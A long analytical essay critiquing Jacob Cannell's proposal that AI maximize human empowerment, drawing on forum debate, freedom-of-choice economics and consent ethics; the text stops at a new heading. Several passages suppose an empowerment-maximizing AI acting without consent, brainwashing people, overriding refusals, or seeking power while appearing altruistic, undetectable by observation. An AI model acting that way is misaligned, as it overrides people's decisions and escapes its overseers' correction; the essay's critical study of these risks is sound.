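Cannell gave the claim about means a mathematical form in the comments. Suppose a function V scores how good each state of the world is by a person's own values. If w₀ is the state now, w₁ the state one step later, and so on, the value of a plan to her is

V(w₀) + βV(w₁) + β²V(w₂) + …

where β is her discount factor. Now replace V with P, a measure of how much power she has in each state. Cannell's claim is that, as β approaches 1, the best plan for P comes to match the best plan for V, for a wide class of possible values. He appeals to theorems on convergence but doesn't give their exact conditions, and he accepts that some people's values fall outside the class, such as those of someone who wants to die.

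The closer β is to 1, the more of a plan's value lies in the distant future. At β = 0.99 per year, the first ten years carry about 10% of the total weight, and at 0.999 about 1%. Someone with a factor of 0.999 therefore loses little by spending a decade gathering resources. A patient astronomer and a patient composer might both start by looking after their health, saving money and getting an education, while an impatient astronomer would buy a telescope right away.

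Cannell accepts that real people are not this patient. An AI that maximized only a person's long-term empowerment would always have them save $100 rather than spend it on a good meal. This is why his title includes the word "almost". He proposes that the AI use a learned model of people's values for the short term and empowerment for the long term, and he thinks short-term wants are much easier to learn. He also suggests matching the AI's discount factor to people's. He thinks the conflict would shrink with time anyway, since people discount the future partly because they cannot predict it and will not live to see most of it.

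A commenter who had considered doing research on empowerment replied that the boundary between short and long term is hard to set. If it is too close, the AI is short-sighted, and if it is too far away, the AI never lets anyone spend their money. He cited the Lunar Lander copilot that hovered instead of landing. Cannell answered that the game is too short to test his claim. He said landing safely would be the empowering choice if fuel were limited, a crash meant death, and the pilot could live for years after landing. Cannell is probably right about the lander, but only because landing would preserve the pilot's later options. His answer doesn't cover choices that use up options, such as the meal, or the commenter's examples of a submarine trip and a protester tied to a tree.

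Patience does not fully solve the problem even in theory. In a standard economic model, a person's enjoyment each year rises with the logarithm of what she spends. Whatever interest her savings earn, her best plan is to spend a fraction 1 − β of her wealth each year, which is 10% at β = 0.9 and 1% at β = 0.99. An AI that treated her wealth as her power would have her spend nothing. As β approaches 1, the two plans become almost identical, but her plan remains far better for her because all of her enjoyment comes from the small fraction she spends.

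Cannell also argues that goals converge quickly compared with a human life. He counts about 10¹¹ cycles of the brain's fastest rhythms before a person reproduces, far more steps than artificial agents need before empowerment becomes useful to them. But the comparison is weak, because those agents act in small worlds with little to control beyond a few keys, doors and blocks. We can't infer from their success after a few dozen steps how many years a person's goals take to converge.

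### The concept, the training and the goal

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who concentrates on brain algorithms, separated three claims in the comments on Cannell's post:

- *The concept:* an advanced AI is likely to have learned an efficient and robust notion of empowerment.
- *The training:* Cannell's proposed method would produce an AI that wants to maximize humanity's empowerment in that sense.
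- *The goal:* it would be good if an AI tried to do this.

Byrnes was somewhat skeptical about the concept of empowerment. His own concept of it gives him no idea how someone would spend $1 trillion to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. An AI that learned the concept from everyday examples of people helping each other might be equally unsure how to apply it to a very strange future. He suggested that researchers work out the formula themselves and train the AI on many worked examples. Cannell replied that designers would build an approximation of empowerment into the AI as its core objective, as researchers already do with simple agents, so he did not expect the AI to get its goal from a learned concept. This answers the objection about everyday examples, but the designers must then get the formula right, including the time horizon and the set of actions a person could feasibly take.

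The training worried Byrnes more. Cannell's best guess, which he calls "correlation-guided proxy matching", comes from a theory of how the brain attaches innate drives to learned concepts. For example, there is some evidence that people are born with a detector for three dark blobs in a rough triangle. It tends to fire when a face is present, so the brain could use it to find the more sophisticated concept of a face it has learned and connect a drive to that.

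Byrnes asked what crude signal would play this role for empowerment, and used human empathy to show how it could go wrong. If a person finds it unpleasant to learn that someone else is helpless, she can relieve the feeling by helping, by avoiding the thought, or by deciding that the other person doesn't matter. A designer would want the AI to learn only the first response, and it's unclear how to ensure that. Cannell replied that his post does not claim the method would work, and that designers of a self-empowering AI would face the same problem, because its objective would also have to refer to something inside a learned model.

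He uses this symmetry throughout. Anyone who finds a reason why a human-empowering AI could not work, he says, has probably found a reason why a self-empowering AI could not work either. This is a good answer to the objection that nobody can compute empowerment well enough to use it, but a much weaker answer to the worry that designers will specify the wrong target. If agents with almost any long-term goal seek power for themselves, as Cannell believes, then a power-seeking AI can arise without anyone specifying "self" correctly, whereas an AI will empower people only if somebody specifies "people" correctly. Because the two designs differ so little, the human-empowering one is easier to build, but an error in one component could be enough to produce the self-empowering one.

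It would also be hard to catch such an error by watching the AI. Cannell accepts that an altruistic AI would at first act much like a selfish one, because it needs power to help anyone and so would begin by gaining power for itself. He calls this "probably bad news". One difference he expects is that an altruistic AI would support uploading, the transfer of human minds to computers, while a selfish one probably would not, but that would be very late to discover the error. He therefore proposes that researchers inspect the AI's internal workings and test it in closed simulated worlds whose inhabitants have no concept of a computer.

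In a longer response, *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes (2022) strongly supported such simulations as an extra layer of protection, but he worried that training that produces a safe AI in a world without computers might produce an unsafe one in ours.

### Means and ends

Byrnes's strongest disagreement was about the goal itself. In his longer response, he uses T for what people ultimately want, such as friendship, beauty and fun, and P for the power that helps them get it. An AI that maximized P would have a reason to stop people from spending their power on T, and from wanting T at all, since people who want T will spend power on it.

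Cannell replied that having power now helps people achieve their goals later. He imagines this happening in two stages, with the AI first building up people's power and handing it over, and people then using it however they like. Byrnes liked this outcome but asked why the AI would let the second stage begin, since an AI that always wants people to have more power later would keep putting it off.

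Cannell's solution was to have the AI maximize people's empowerment at a set date. If that date were 2048, its goal would not depend on how people spent their power in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid the problem, and Cannell suggested replacing the single date with a continuous schedule, combined with a learned discount rate and a learned model of short-term values. This improves the proposal but gives up much of the simplicity that made it attractive, because someone has to decide when people may spend their power, and the AI has to learn a good deal about what they want. Byrnes suspects that with a good enough model of people's wants, the empowerment term would be unnecessary or even harmful. An AI that aimed at human flourishing could work out that power helps people flourish.

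Byrnes also compared two ways an AI could empower someone. It could spend Monday gathering resources and give them to her on Tuesday, or it could spend Monday brainwashing her to be power-hungry, so that from Tuesday she gathers more resources herself. He didn't see how the formula would favor the first plan in the way we want. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than any human would do better to produce the wealth itself. But this gives the AI a reason to avoid brainwashing only when brainwashing is less efficient. Cannell also describes persuading people to seek more empowerment as "fairly low hanging fruit".

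Charlie Steiner, another commenter, compared people's changing values to water running downhill. Values that develop in their own way might settle in a nearby pond, while an AI that maximized empowerment would send everyone's values to the same ocean. Cannell objected that such an AI would have no incentive to change anyone's long-term goals, though it might try to make people more patient. Steiner answered that even if the AI left those goals alone, it would still have an incentive to erase their effect on the world.

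Cannell also argues from evolution that the means are close to what we value. He traces the human drives for knowledge, status and even fun back to empowerment, with sex as the main exception. Byrnes distinguished two versions of this argument. In one, people are born wanting empowerment and learn that status and fun help them get it. In the other, people are born wanting status and fun, and evolution gave them these wants because such wants tended to empower our ancestors. Fear of heights seems to fit the second version. It protects a child's future options by keeping her away from cliffs, but she can feel it without thinking about her options.

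In the comments Cannell mostly accepted the second version, although he later argued that infants learn to seek status through a general drive to control whatever affects them. The difference matters because, if people want fun for its own sake, an AI that increased their control but removed their fun would take away something they value, however they came to value it. Steiner drew a parallel with AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to explain beauty by how surprisingly well a thing can be compressed into a shorter description. Music is compressible, but an AI that maximized surprising compressibility would not produce music.

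### People who care about others

The argument so far assumes that each person's goals concern only her own future. But a mother who pays for her child's education ends up with less money and fewer options. If she cares more about the child's future than her own, an AI that maximizes her empowerment serves her badly, however patient she is.

Cannell agrees that maximizing one person's empowerment could be "a tragic failure" and offers two possible fixes. One is to empower humanity, or agents in general, but this leaves open how to combine the empowerment estimates for different people. The other is to stop treating each brain as a separate agent. He suggests that when someone imagines a friend's reaction, her brain partly simulates the friend, so altruism would depend on how these simulated people share control of the brain. He does not develop this into something an AI could compute.

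The broader target of empowering all agents helps the mother's child, but it needs a different argument. Convergence is supposed to show that power helps a particular agent get whatever it wants. The mother cares more about her child than about a stranger, so she does not want everyone's power to count equally. An impartial AI may well be better for the world than one devoted to her, but showing that requires a moral argument, not just facts about which means are useful.

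The choice of whom an AI empowers can have drastic effects. Cannell accepts that an AI empowering only a specific group of people might try to end reproduction, because it takes up a lot of their resources. He expects this problem to fade as the group gets wider.

Some people would also want less power for themselves. One commenter suggested that a person might want others to have power, might know that power would corrupt her values, or might prefer not to be able to destroy the sun with a typo.

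### Whether people seek empowerment

Video games provide some evidence on whether people seek empowerment when nobody gives them a goal. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) studied 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players begin with four elements and combine them to create up to 720 more complex objects. According to the summary by Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, the players appeared to favor objects that were useful in many further combinations over those useful in few.

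Lidayan and colleagues ran their own study with Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game in which players gather food, make tools and fight monsters. They analyzed data from 24 adults and 26 children aged at least eight, who played for up to 20 minutes without a score or stated objective. For each situation a player encountered, the researchers computed channel capacity one step ahead, using only the results that player had seen. They counted untried actions as unpredictable, which lowers the capacity, and then added up the capacities for all situations. They also measured the variety of situations each player visited (entropy) and the novelty of what the player tried (information gain).

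Players with higher empowerment and entropy reached more of the game's milestones, such as making a pickaxe or mining coal. The 2025 paper found no such relationship for information gain. The journal version, *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026), reports that all three measures were related to progress in adults, but only entropy and empowerment were in children. Entropy rose quickly and then leveled off, while empowerment rose steadily. The researchers suggest that entropy may be the better guide early in exploration and empowerment later.

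The relationship between empowerment and progress arises partly from how empowerment is measured. A player who tries more actions in more situations will usually score higher on empowerment and reach more milestones. In the same study, AI agents trained to seek novelty scored higher on empowerment than the children did, although their training did not reward it. So a high score does not show that a player was seeking empowerment, and the journal version's suggestion that empowerment appeared to drive human performance is stronger than the evidence supports. Lidayan and colleagues caution that the sample was small and that the results depend on how they described the game's states.

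The Little Alchemy result is closer to evidence that people seek empowerment, because it concerns what players chose to make. But an object with many uses is also the best way to discover more objects, and players may just enjoy discovery. Other work that Lidayan and colleagues cite links empowerment to "flow", the feeling of spontaneous mastery, which is some reason to think people enjoy control itself. Byrnes could accept that people enjoy control and still deny that it is all, or almost all, they want.

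None of this tests Cannell's claim about the long term, since Crafter players had 20 minutes and the measure covered only the next step. Players also weren't asked to give up control for something they cared about more. A study of values would need to offer that trade, and Cannell's example of the $100 meal suggests that many people would take it.

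## Where more options conflict with preferences and wellbeing

Someone who spends $100 on a good meal gives up other uses of the money for something she values more. An AI that maximized her empowerment would record only the loss, because the formula counts the states she can reach and doesn't measure how good they are. Economists have studied the same difficulty since the 1980s in work on freedom of choice. They compare sets of options, such as the careers open to two graduates, and ask which set offers more freedom. One of their theorems gives the assumptions needed to answer by counting options, and empowerment meets all of them.

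### A theorem about counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking sets of options:

- *No choice:* any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom, whatever the options are.
- *Some choice:* two options together offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- *Independence:* adding the same new option to two sets never changes how they rank against each other, and neither does removing an option from both.

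Only one ranking satisfies the axioms and is also transitive, meaning that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. In that ranking, the set with more options always offers more freedom.

The proof uses four options, a, b, c and d. By the first axiom, {a} ties with {c}, and adding b to both makes {a, b} tie with {b, c}. Likewise, {b} ties with {d}, and adding c to both makes {b, c} tie with {c, d}. So {a, b} ties with {c, d}. Swapping options one at a time in this way shows that any two sets of the same size tie. By the second axiom, {a, b} ranks above {a}. Adding c to both shows that {a, b, c} ranks above {a, c}, and further additions show that one extra option always increases freedom. A larger set therefore ranks above its own smaller subsets, and since each of those ties with every other set of its size, the larger set ranks above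 every smaller set.

Empowerment without noise is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, and it obeys all three axioms. An agent that can reach only one state has 0 bits, whether the state is wonderful or dreadful. A second reachable state raises this to 1 bit. Adding the same new state to two situations leaves the larger one larger. Each additional state adds less than the one before, from 1 bit for the second to 0.014 for the 101st. This affects how gambles are valued (even odds of 1 state or 16 average 2 bits, the same as 4 states for certain) but not the ranking of situations that involve no chance. Noise lowers the score for results that an agent can't bring about reliably, whether or not they are worth having. Someone who can choose which of eight painful illnesses to have therefore scores higher (3 bits) than someone who can choose between two healthy lives (1 bit).

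The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen rejected the first axiom. He imagined going home from the office in two cases, one where he may only hop on one leg and one where he may only walk normally. Each case offers one option, so the axiom treats them as equally free, which Sen thought absurd for anyone who would rather walk. Being allowed to hop as well as walk doesn't give such a person any freedom worth having either. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, quotes a similar example from Sen, in which a buyer is also offered a second car much like the first but with a defective gearbox. Gustafsson grants that the amount of choice may increase in a trivial sense, but denies that its value does.

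According to *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004), Pattanaik and Xu themselves saw their result as a sort of impossibility theorem, in which plausible axioms lead to a rule too naive to accept. They blamed the independence axiom. A train and a blue car offer the same freedom when each is the only option, so under this axiom, adding a red car to each should leave them tied. But a train and a red car seem to offer more choice than two cars of different colors. Empowerment has the same problem if the analyst's list of states treats the two cars as different.

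Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, tested the axioms by weakening them one at a time. If adding a second option may leave freedom unchanged, the only possible rankings are by number of options and one in which all sets tie. If independence covers only adding options and not removing them, sets can also be ranked by counting options up to some limit, such as ten, beyond which more make no difference. The quality of the options remains irrelevant after either change, so the first axiom is mainly responsible for that irrelevance, and Sen was right to direct his objection at it.

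### When counting makes sense

Foster thinks counting options is reasonable when we know nothing that distinguishes one from another. He describes the economist Kenneth Arrow's method, which assigns a probability to each set of preferences a person might turn out to have, then averages the value of her best option across them. If every possible ranking of the options is equally likely, this method can give the same result as counting. For example, if nine options are worth 1 to 9 points to her in an unknown order, a single option is worth 5 points on average, the best of two 6.7 and the best of four 8, whichever options they are.

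Cannell defends empowerment on similar grounds. He thinks the AI should treat a very wide range of human values as possible in the far future, and that maximizing empowerment is then equivalent to maximizing value averaged over that range. But the equivalence holds only if we know much less about future values than we do. Nobody knows what music people will like in 2100, but they will almost certainly prefer health to illness. An AI that counted every state equally would discard this useful information.

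One proposed fix counts only the options that some reasonable person might rank first. Oddly, adding a better option can then lower the count. A condemned prisoner who can choose between hanging and the electric chair has two options that count, because reasonable people could prefer either. If the prisoner may also choose to live, every reasonable person would choose that, so only one option counts.

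The ranking Foster calls effective freedom avoids this. It ranks one set of options at least as high as another if, under every preference the person might have, the first set's best option is at least as good as the second's. Adding life to the prisoner's options therefore counts as an improvement. But it can't rank many pairs of sets, such as a concert and a hike when the person might turn out to prefer either. An AI that needs a single number would have to judge how likely each preference is, so it would need at least part of the model of human values that empowerment was supposed to replace. The same is true of the "preference-based freedom rankings" that *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (2023) traces to Sen's work.

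In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) argued that options can matter even if a person doesn't choose them. Standard economic theory, he observed, implies that a consumer would be no worse off if she lost every option except the one she was going to pick. He disagreed, and compared someone who starves for lack of food with someone who fasts for religious reasons. Both go hungry, but he thought the second person was better off because she could have eaten.

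Gustafsson argues that choice has no value of its own, and an insurance example can illustrate his argument. A woman can buy insurance or go without, and either decision is reasonable. If choice is valuable in itself, her freedom is more valuable than that of a woman who must buy insurance. Offering her free insurance as well can't make her freedom less valuable. But free insurance is clearly the best of the three options, so the other two add nothing valuable to it. A woman whose only option is free insurance must therefore have freedom at least as valuable as that of the woman with three options, and more valuable than that of the woman who must buy, even though neither woman with a single option has any choice.

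Cannell defends options as means, so he could accept Gustafsson's conclusion. Sen's view supports empowerment more strongly, because it gives an AI a reason to protect options that a person will never use. Neither view implies that every reachable state should count equally.

### Choices that use up options

One of Cannell's critics gave a risky submarine trip and a protester tied to a tree as cases in which people reasonably give up options. Cannell added the example of a $100 meal. He argued that most such cases convert one kind of empowerment into another. Dinner with friends turns money into friendships, and a submarine tourist brings back knowledge and a story to tell. He found a real conflict only in short-term pleasures, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home. He thought even this conflict should fade once people became "posthumans" who could have any pleasure for free.

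An AI might therefore tolerate the trip, but not for the tourist's reason, which may simply be that she wants to see the sea floor. If a good simulation could give her the same knowledge and an equally good story, the AI would have a reason to keep her on land, where she can't drown. The protester is harder to accommodate. While tied to the tree she can do almost nothing, and the protest works because nobody can safely fell a tree she can't leave. An assistant that added a quick-release catch to the rope would raise her empowerment and weaken her protest. Her loss of options is a conversion only if saving the forest widens her own options later, which may not happen if she is old or lives far away.

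Long commitments are also a counterexample to the claim that the conflict is confined to the short term. Suppose a woman could live each year in any of four ways, but in only two of them while she is bringing up a child. Over 18 years, that makes about 69 billion possible histories without the child (4¹⁸) and 262,144 with the child (2¹⁸). If she would remember which history she had lived, each would lead to a different state, and having the child would reduce her empowerment from 36 bits to 18. Cannell's proposal to use learned values for the short term and empowerment for the long term doesn't help much, because 18 years would count as long term under any division that gives empowerment a substantial role.

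The calculation leaves out her effects on the child. Including them could raise her score considerably, because few things respond to a person's actions as much as a small child does. But the score would then rise with her influence over him, and that part of it would fall as he learned to make up his own mind, which most parents hope their children will do.

Vows raise a different problem, though Cannell accounts well for some of them. A person who binds herself never to take an addictive drug gives up one option to avoid losing many others, and an AI that looked far enough ahead would help her. But a nun who vows to own nothing is not protecting her later options. Making the promise doesn't lower her empowerment, since she could still physically buy a house, but giving away her savings to keep it does. Her vow is for life, so looking further ahead does not recover the loss. An AI that maximized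 her empowerment would have a reason to keep the savings available to her. That would be right for nuns who later leave and wrong for those who stay, and the empowerment score does not distinguish between the two groups.

### A person who knows what she wants

Effective empowerment depends on what a person actually does, but it can still conflict with her preferences, because it gives the lowest possible score to someone who always wants the same thing. Suppose a restaurant serves eight dishes and a woman always orders the mushroom soup, the only one she really likes. Her orders are predictable, so her effective empowerment over what she eats is 0 bits, while a customer who orders at random scores 3 bits.

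An assistant that maximized the woman's effective empowerment would even have a reason to take away the one dish she wants. She has no second favorite, so if the restaurant stopped serving the soup, she would pick one of the seven other dishes at random. Her effective empowerment would rise from 0 to log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. The table compares this result with other measures, and counts each dish as a separate state.

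| Measure | All eight dishes | Without the soup |
|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | 3 bits | 2.81 bits |
| Effective empowerment | 0 bits | 2.81 bits |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues' discrete choice | 1 state | 7 states |

Channel capacity avoids the zero because it counts everything she could order, regardless of what she usually orders. Du and colleagues' estimates avoid it similarly, by simulating random actions instead of the user's habits. Both measures fall when the soup disappears, but they would fall just as much if the restaurant dropped a dish she never eats.

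Myers and colleagues' theorem avoids the zero by assuming that the person's goal varies evenly over all the possibilities. If the woman had eight equally common moods, and each made her want a different dish, she could order without hesitation every time and still score 3 bits. So constancy lowers the score, but decisiveness does not. This is still a serious fault, because people tend to be most constant about what matters most to them. A diabetic who never misses her insulin and a father who never hits his children would both score 0 for those choices.

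A low score does less harm in Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant, where it marks work the programmer can hand over. The assistant does not try to raise her score by making her less predictable. Heitzig and Potham's metric avoids the problem because it measures which goals a person could attain rather than which actions she takes.

### Choice, challenge and control

Choosing takes effort, even when the options are good. In *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), the psychologists Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table in a grocery store, sometimes with 24 jams and sometimes with 6. Of the shoppers who stopped, 3% bought a jar when there were 24 jams, compared with 30% when there were 6. The experiment became the standard example of *choice overload*, the idea that too many options make people less able or willing to choose, or less happy with what they chose.

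Later experiments often failed to find the effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of having more options was virtually zero, but results varied widely, with more options helping in some experiments and hurting in others. *Choice overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) analyzed 99 observations covering 7,202 participants and found that overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare, the decision itself is difficult (because time is short, for example), people are unsure what they like, or they want to choose without much effort.

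Choice overload occurs in some settings but isn't a general law, and it is one of the weaker objections to empowerment. Foster notes that treating a larger set as better assumes the burden of deciding doesn't outweigh the benefit. A capable assistant could keep that burden low by showing people a few good options and leaving the rest available. But the basic formula gives the assistant no reason to do this, because it ignores the effort of choosing unless the analyst limits the action set to what a person can think through. Heitzig and Potham's metric, by contrast, has an optimal menu size.

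Challenge is harder to reconcile with empowerment because the score is higher when success is reliable. Suppose a woman plays chess against an equally skilled opponent, and ignore draws. If she tries to win, she wins half the time, and if she tries to lose, she always loses. The channel from her choice to the result has a capacity of log₂ 1.25, or 0.32 bits. Against a weak opponent whom she can beat whenever she likes, the capacity is 1 bit. An assistant that chose her opponents to maximize this score would pick weak ones, although most players would soon be bored. It could raise the score by offering both kinds of opponent if it counted games against different people as different states, but the even match would still add less than another easy one.

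Some good things give a person almost no control. A sunset looks much the same whatever the person watching it does. A friend who always did as she asked would give her more control than a friend with a mind of his own. Pettit (2001) reports a related complaint by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who accused Sen of an "athletic" image of people, in which life is valuable only so far as they actively choose most of what is in it. If they are well fed, for example, this must result from their own choice and effort rather than from someone looking after them. Pettit thinks the charge would be damaging if it were accurate. Whether or not it is fair to Sen, it applies to empowerment, under which care counts only for what it later enables a person to do.

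There is nevertheless considerable evidence that people are better off with some control over their lives. *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged* (Langer and Rodin, 1976) compared residents on two floors of a nursing home. Residents on one floor heard a talk about their responsibility for themselves, chose a plant to look after and picked an evening to see a film. Those on the other floor heard that the staff were responsible for them, and received a plant that the nurses watered. Three weeks later the first group was happier and more active. In a follow-up after 18 months, 7 of its 47 members had died, compared with 13 of 44 in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance.

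Larger studies suggest the same, although they are observational. *Low job control and risk of coronary heart disease in Whitehall II (prospective cohort) study* (Bosma et al., 1997) followed British civil servants for about five years. Those who twice reported little control over their work had nearly double the odds of later heart disease compared with those who twice reported a lot. *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness* (Inglehart et al., 2008) found that happiness had risen since 1981 in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data, and linked the rise to a growing sense of free choice.

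These studies are mostly about whether people feel in charge of things that matter to them, not how many futures they could bring about. Choosing a plant and a film night would barely change the nursing-home residents' empowerment over any long horizon. The evidence is a good reason for an AI not to take control away from people, and to give more to those who have very little. It is much less informative about whether to add options for people who already have plenty.

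### Choosing which abilities count

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the *capability approach*, which also judges people's lives by what they are able to do, but selects which abilities matter instead of counting states. Foster summarizes Sen's definition of a capability as a genuine opportunity to be or do something that a person values and has good reason to value. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen gives the example of a person who goes hungry because wages are low. Nobody stops her from looking for better work, but she is not free from hunger. He adds that major famines have happened when food was fairly plentiful and the law protected everyone's property, because groups such as landless laborers could no longer get enough to eat. Empowerment measures what people can actually do, so it would register a famine that would not show up in a list of legal rights.

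Empowerment and Nussbaum's capability approach differ on which abilities matter. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of the senses and imagination, emotional attachment, practical reason, affiliation with others, concern for other species, play, and control over one's environment. Suppose one town has a shop that sells 1,000 breakfast cereals, and another has a shop that sells ten and a playing field. If a resident chooses a cereal and, where possible, whether to play, she has about 10 bits of empowerment in the first town and 4.3 in the second. Measuring empowerment over a longer horizon would correct this kind of mistake for schooling, because reading opens up many later options. It would do less for play, which people value mainly while they are playing.

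Nussbaum also asks that everyone reach a threshold in each capability, and on her view a surplus in one cannot make up for a shortage in another. A wider choice of cereals could therefore never compensate for a lack of bodily integrity, but a system that maximizes total bits of empowerment would accept that exchange if there were enough cereals.

A drawback of this approach is that somebody has to choose the list. Sen preferred to leave the choice to public discussion, while Nussbaum treats her list as open to revision. Asking people what they want is not enough, because their wants may have adapted to what was available. Foster describes Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher after her society bars women from civil engineering. Jill still prefers engineering, but a woman who grew up under that restriction might never have thought of it. A list that includes access to work could protect that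 woman, whereas a survey of her preferences would not.

An engineer could build part of this into empowerment by restricting S′, the later state in the formula, to chosen features of a person's life, such as her health, movements and company. The number of cereals would then no longer affect the score. But the score would still depend on how many different states of those features she could bring about, so being able to bring about ten different states of ill health would count for more than being able to stay well.

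## Consent, refusal and giving up control

Even a score restricted to the most important abilities would leave out whether the person agreed to have them raised. Consent is permission that someone gives freely and with an adequate understanding of what she is permitting. It can make an act acceptable that would otherwise wrong her. For example, a surgeon can legally make a cut with a patient's consent that would be a crime if an attacker made it. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice for her own good without her consent.

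Consent is different from preference. Suppose a dentist whitens a patient's teeth, free of charge, while she is sedated for a filling. She is delighted with the result and would have said yes if he had asked, but she can still reasonably complain that the decision wasn't his. People also consent to things they don't want, as when a man agrees to lend his brother a car but hopes the brother will change his mind.

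### What the formula omits

Empowerment is a property of the situation a person is in, however she got there, whereas permission is a fact about how she got there. If the dentist's patient can do the same things afterward either way, her score is the same whether he asked or not. An analyst could add a record of her answer to the description of the state. The formula would still count only the different futures she can bring about, and a signed form adds none unless it changes what her later actions can do. (An unauthorized treatment might even add one, since she could sue.)

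For an AI that maximizes one person's empowerment, the problem can be set out as an argument:

1. The AI ranks its actions only by how much the person will be able to bring about.
2. Some actions that raise the score bypass her decision, such as treating her without asking or hiding an alternative from her.
3. Nothing in the score counts against an action because it bypasses her decision.
4. So the AI will take such an action whenever it scores higher than the alternatives, unless something other than the score forbids it.

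How often the AI would act without consent depends on how much asking lowers the expected empowerment score. Asking usually takes a few seconds, and people accept most offers that are plainly good for them. Suppose a treatment would raise a woman's score from 10 bits to 12, and there is a 90% chance that she would agree to it. If the AI asks and abides by her answer, the expected score is 11.8 bits. If it goes ahead without asking, the score is 12, because she has no chance to refuse. The AI might still ask, because people who discover a secret treatment tend to stop cooperating, but this reason weakens as the AI gets better at predicting who will find out.

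Goal inference has a similar gap, since an AI that knew the patient's preferences perfectly might also whiten her teeth. However, most people dislike having others decide for them, and an AI that inferred their goals could take this into account, whereas one that maximized their empowerment would ignore it.

In the comments on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, the user JenniferRM argued that caring about empowerment leads to an ethics of consent, because legal rights preserve people's power to act. She strongly suspected that a superintelligence that did not follow the rule "never without my permission" would be morally bad. She proposed an AI that offers help and waits for an answer, like Clippy, the paper-clip assistant in old versions of Microsoft Office. Requiring everyone's permission would let a single objector block decisions that affect everybody, so for those she looked to the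 consent of the governed.

Her proposal would handle the dentist example, but the rule protects the person, not the score. An AI that follows the rule accepts a lower score than it could have had when the person says no. People usually defend such a rule partly on the grounds that those who act without permission often misjudge what others want. That would be a weaker reason to restrain an AI that rarely misjudged.

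### Refusing an improvement

In his post, Cannell answers "yes and no" to the question of whether an AI of this kind would try to change people's brains and values. He expects it to improve itself first. Later, human minds might become the main limit on human empowerment, and the AI would then seek to change some aspects of them. He thinks such changes would probably be in our long-term interest. He also finds it plausible that the AI would want people to upload themselves and the biological population to shrink.

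One commenter was unsure whether an uploaded mind would "fully and properly count" as a person like us, and was uncomfortable with irreversible political steps while that doubt remained. Cannell's proposal partly allows for this, because the objective has to identify the same person over time. If someone is uploaded and the copy is not her, her empowerment ends. But the AI would act on its own view of whether the copy is her. Her doubts would not count in the objective, even though she would cease to exist if the AI wrongly judged the copy to be her.

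Another commenter welcomed empowerment but found power far more satisfying when earned than when given, and compared a gift of power to a video game item that makes a beginner invincible. The commenter could agree that the gift works as promised and still refuse it, so more information wouldn't change the refusal. Earned and given power get the same score, so the AI would withhold the gift only if earning the power built abilities that the gift would not.

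### Binding oneself in advance

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. If they untie him when he begs, they follow his latest wish and break the agreement he made when he could think clearly.

Empowerment can favor either tying Ulysses up or leaving him free as he sails past the Sirens, depending on how the analyst models him. Suppose that if he gets past them he could be in any of 16 ports a month later, and that a wreck counts as one more state. Untied, he could physically sail to any of the ports or steer onto the rocks, which makes 17 states, or 4.09 bits. Tied up until the danger is over, he can reach only the 16 ports, which gives 4 bits. If the analyst counts everything he could physically do, the crew should therefore leave him free.

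Suppose the analyst assumes that the song takes away Ulysses' choice and that he will certainly steer onto the rocks. He then has 0 bits of empowerment if he is free and 4 if he is tied. The same reasoning applies to a person who binds herself never to take an addictive drug. An AI will help her only if its model of her includes the craving, because without it the vow only removes one of her options.

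Neither calculation uses the order that Ulysses gave his crew. Another sailor, alone in his own boat, might know about the Sirens and want to take his chances. If the song would affect him in the same way, the numbers would be the same, and a maximizer that could reach him would tie him up too, even though he refused and Ulysses asked for it.

The commenter who raised the submarine trip and the protester suggested a design with two modes, one that protects a person's options and one that infers her goal and helps her reach it. A higher-level component would switch between them by detecting when she meant to commit herself. He thought this would probably cause many other problems. Ulysses is an example of one, because he seems fully committed to reaching the Sirens once the song begins. The AI couldn't determine from his behavior at that moment which of his two wishes to respect, so it would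 need to know what he had authorized beforehand.

### Delegating, retiring and withdrawing

Some people give up control because they no longer want it. A woman who lets an AI manage her savings keeps her empowerment as long as she can take the account back at any time, but her effective empowerment over the savings drops to zero. An AI that maximized effective empowerment would keep handing back the decisions she had asked it to make.

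Retirement can lower both measures. A surgeon who stops operating at 62 may lose her license and, after some years, her skill. An AI that maximized her empowerment would have a reason to keep her operating, even if she had spent a decade looking forward to gardening.

Withdrawing from society could reduce a person's empowerment even more, since much of what people can do depends on the cooperation of others. *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”* (2023), a blog post, gives the example of an AI that forbids someone to go and live in the mountains because it considers the choice suboptimal. The post proposes a different objective, based on the diversity of states in the universe, and argues that uncertainty would then give people some freedom. The AI could not rule out that the move would turn out well for the person and for everybody else, so it should tolerate choices that look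 like mistakes.

But if a maximizer's best estimate is that he would do worse in the mountains by its measure, keeping him at home has the higher expected score, however uncertain that estimate is. Any tolerance that depended on the AI's ignorance would also shrink as it learned more about him.

### A person who wants to die

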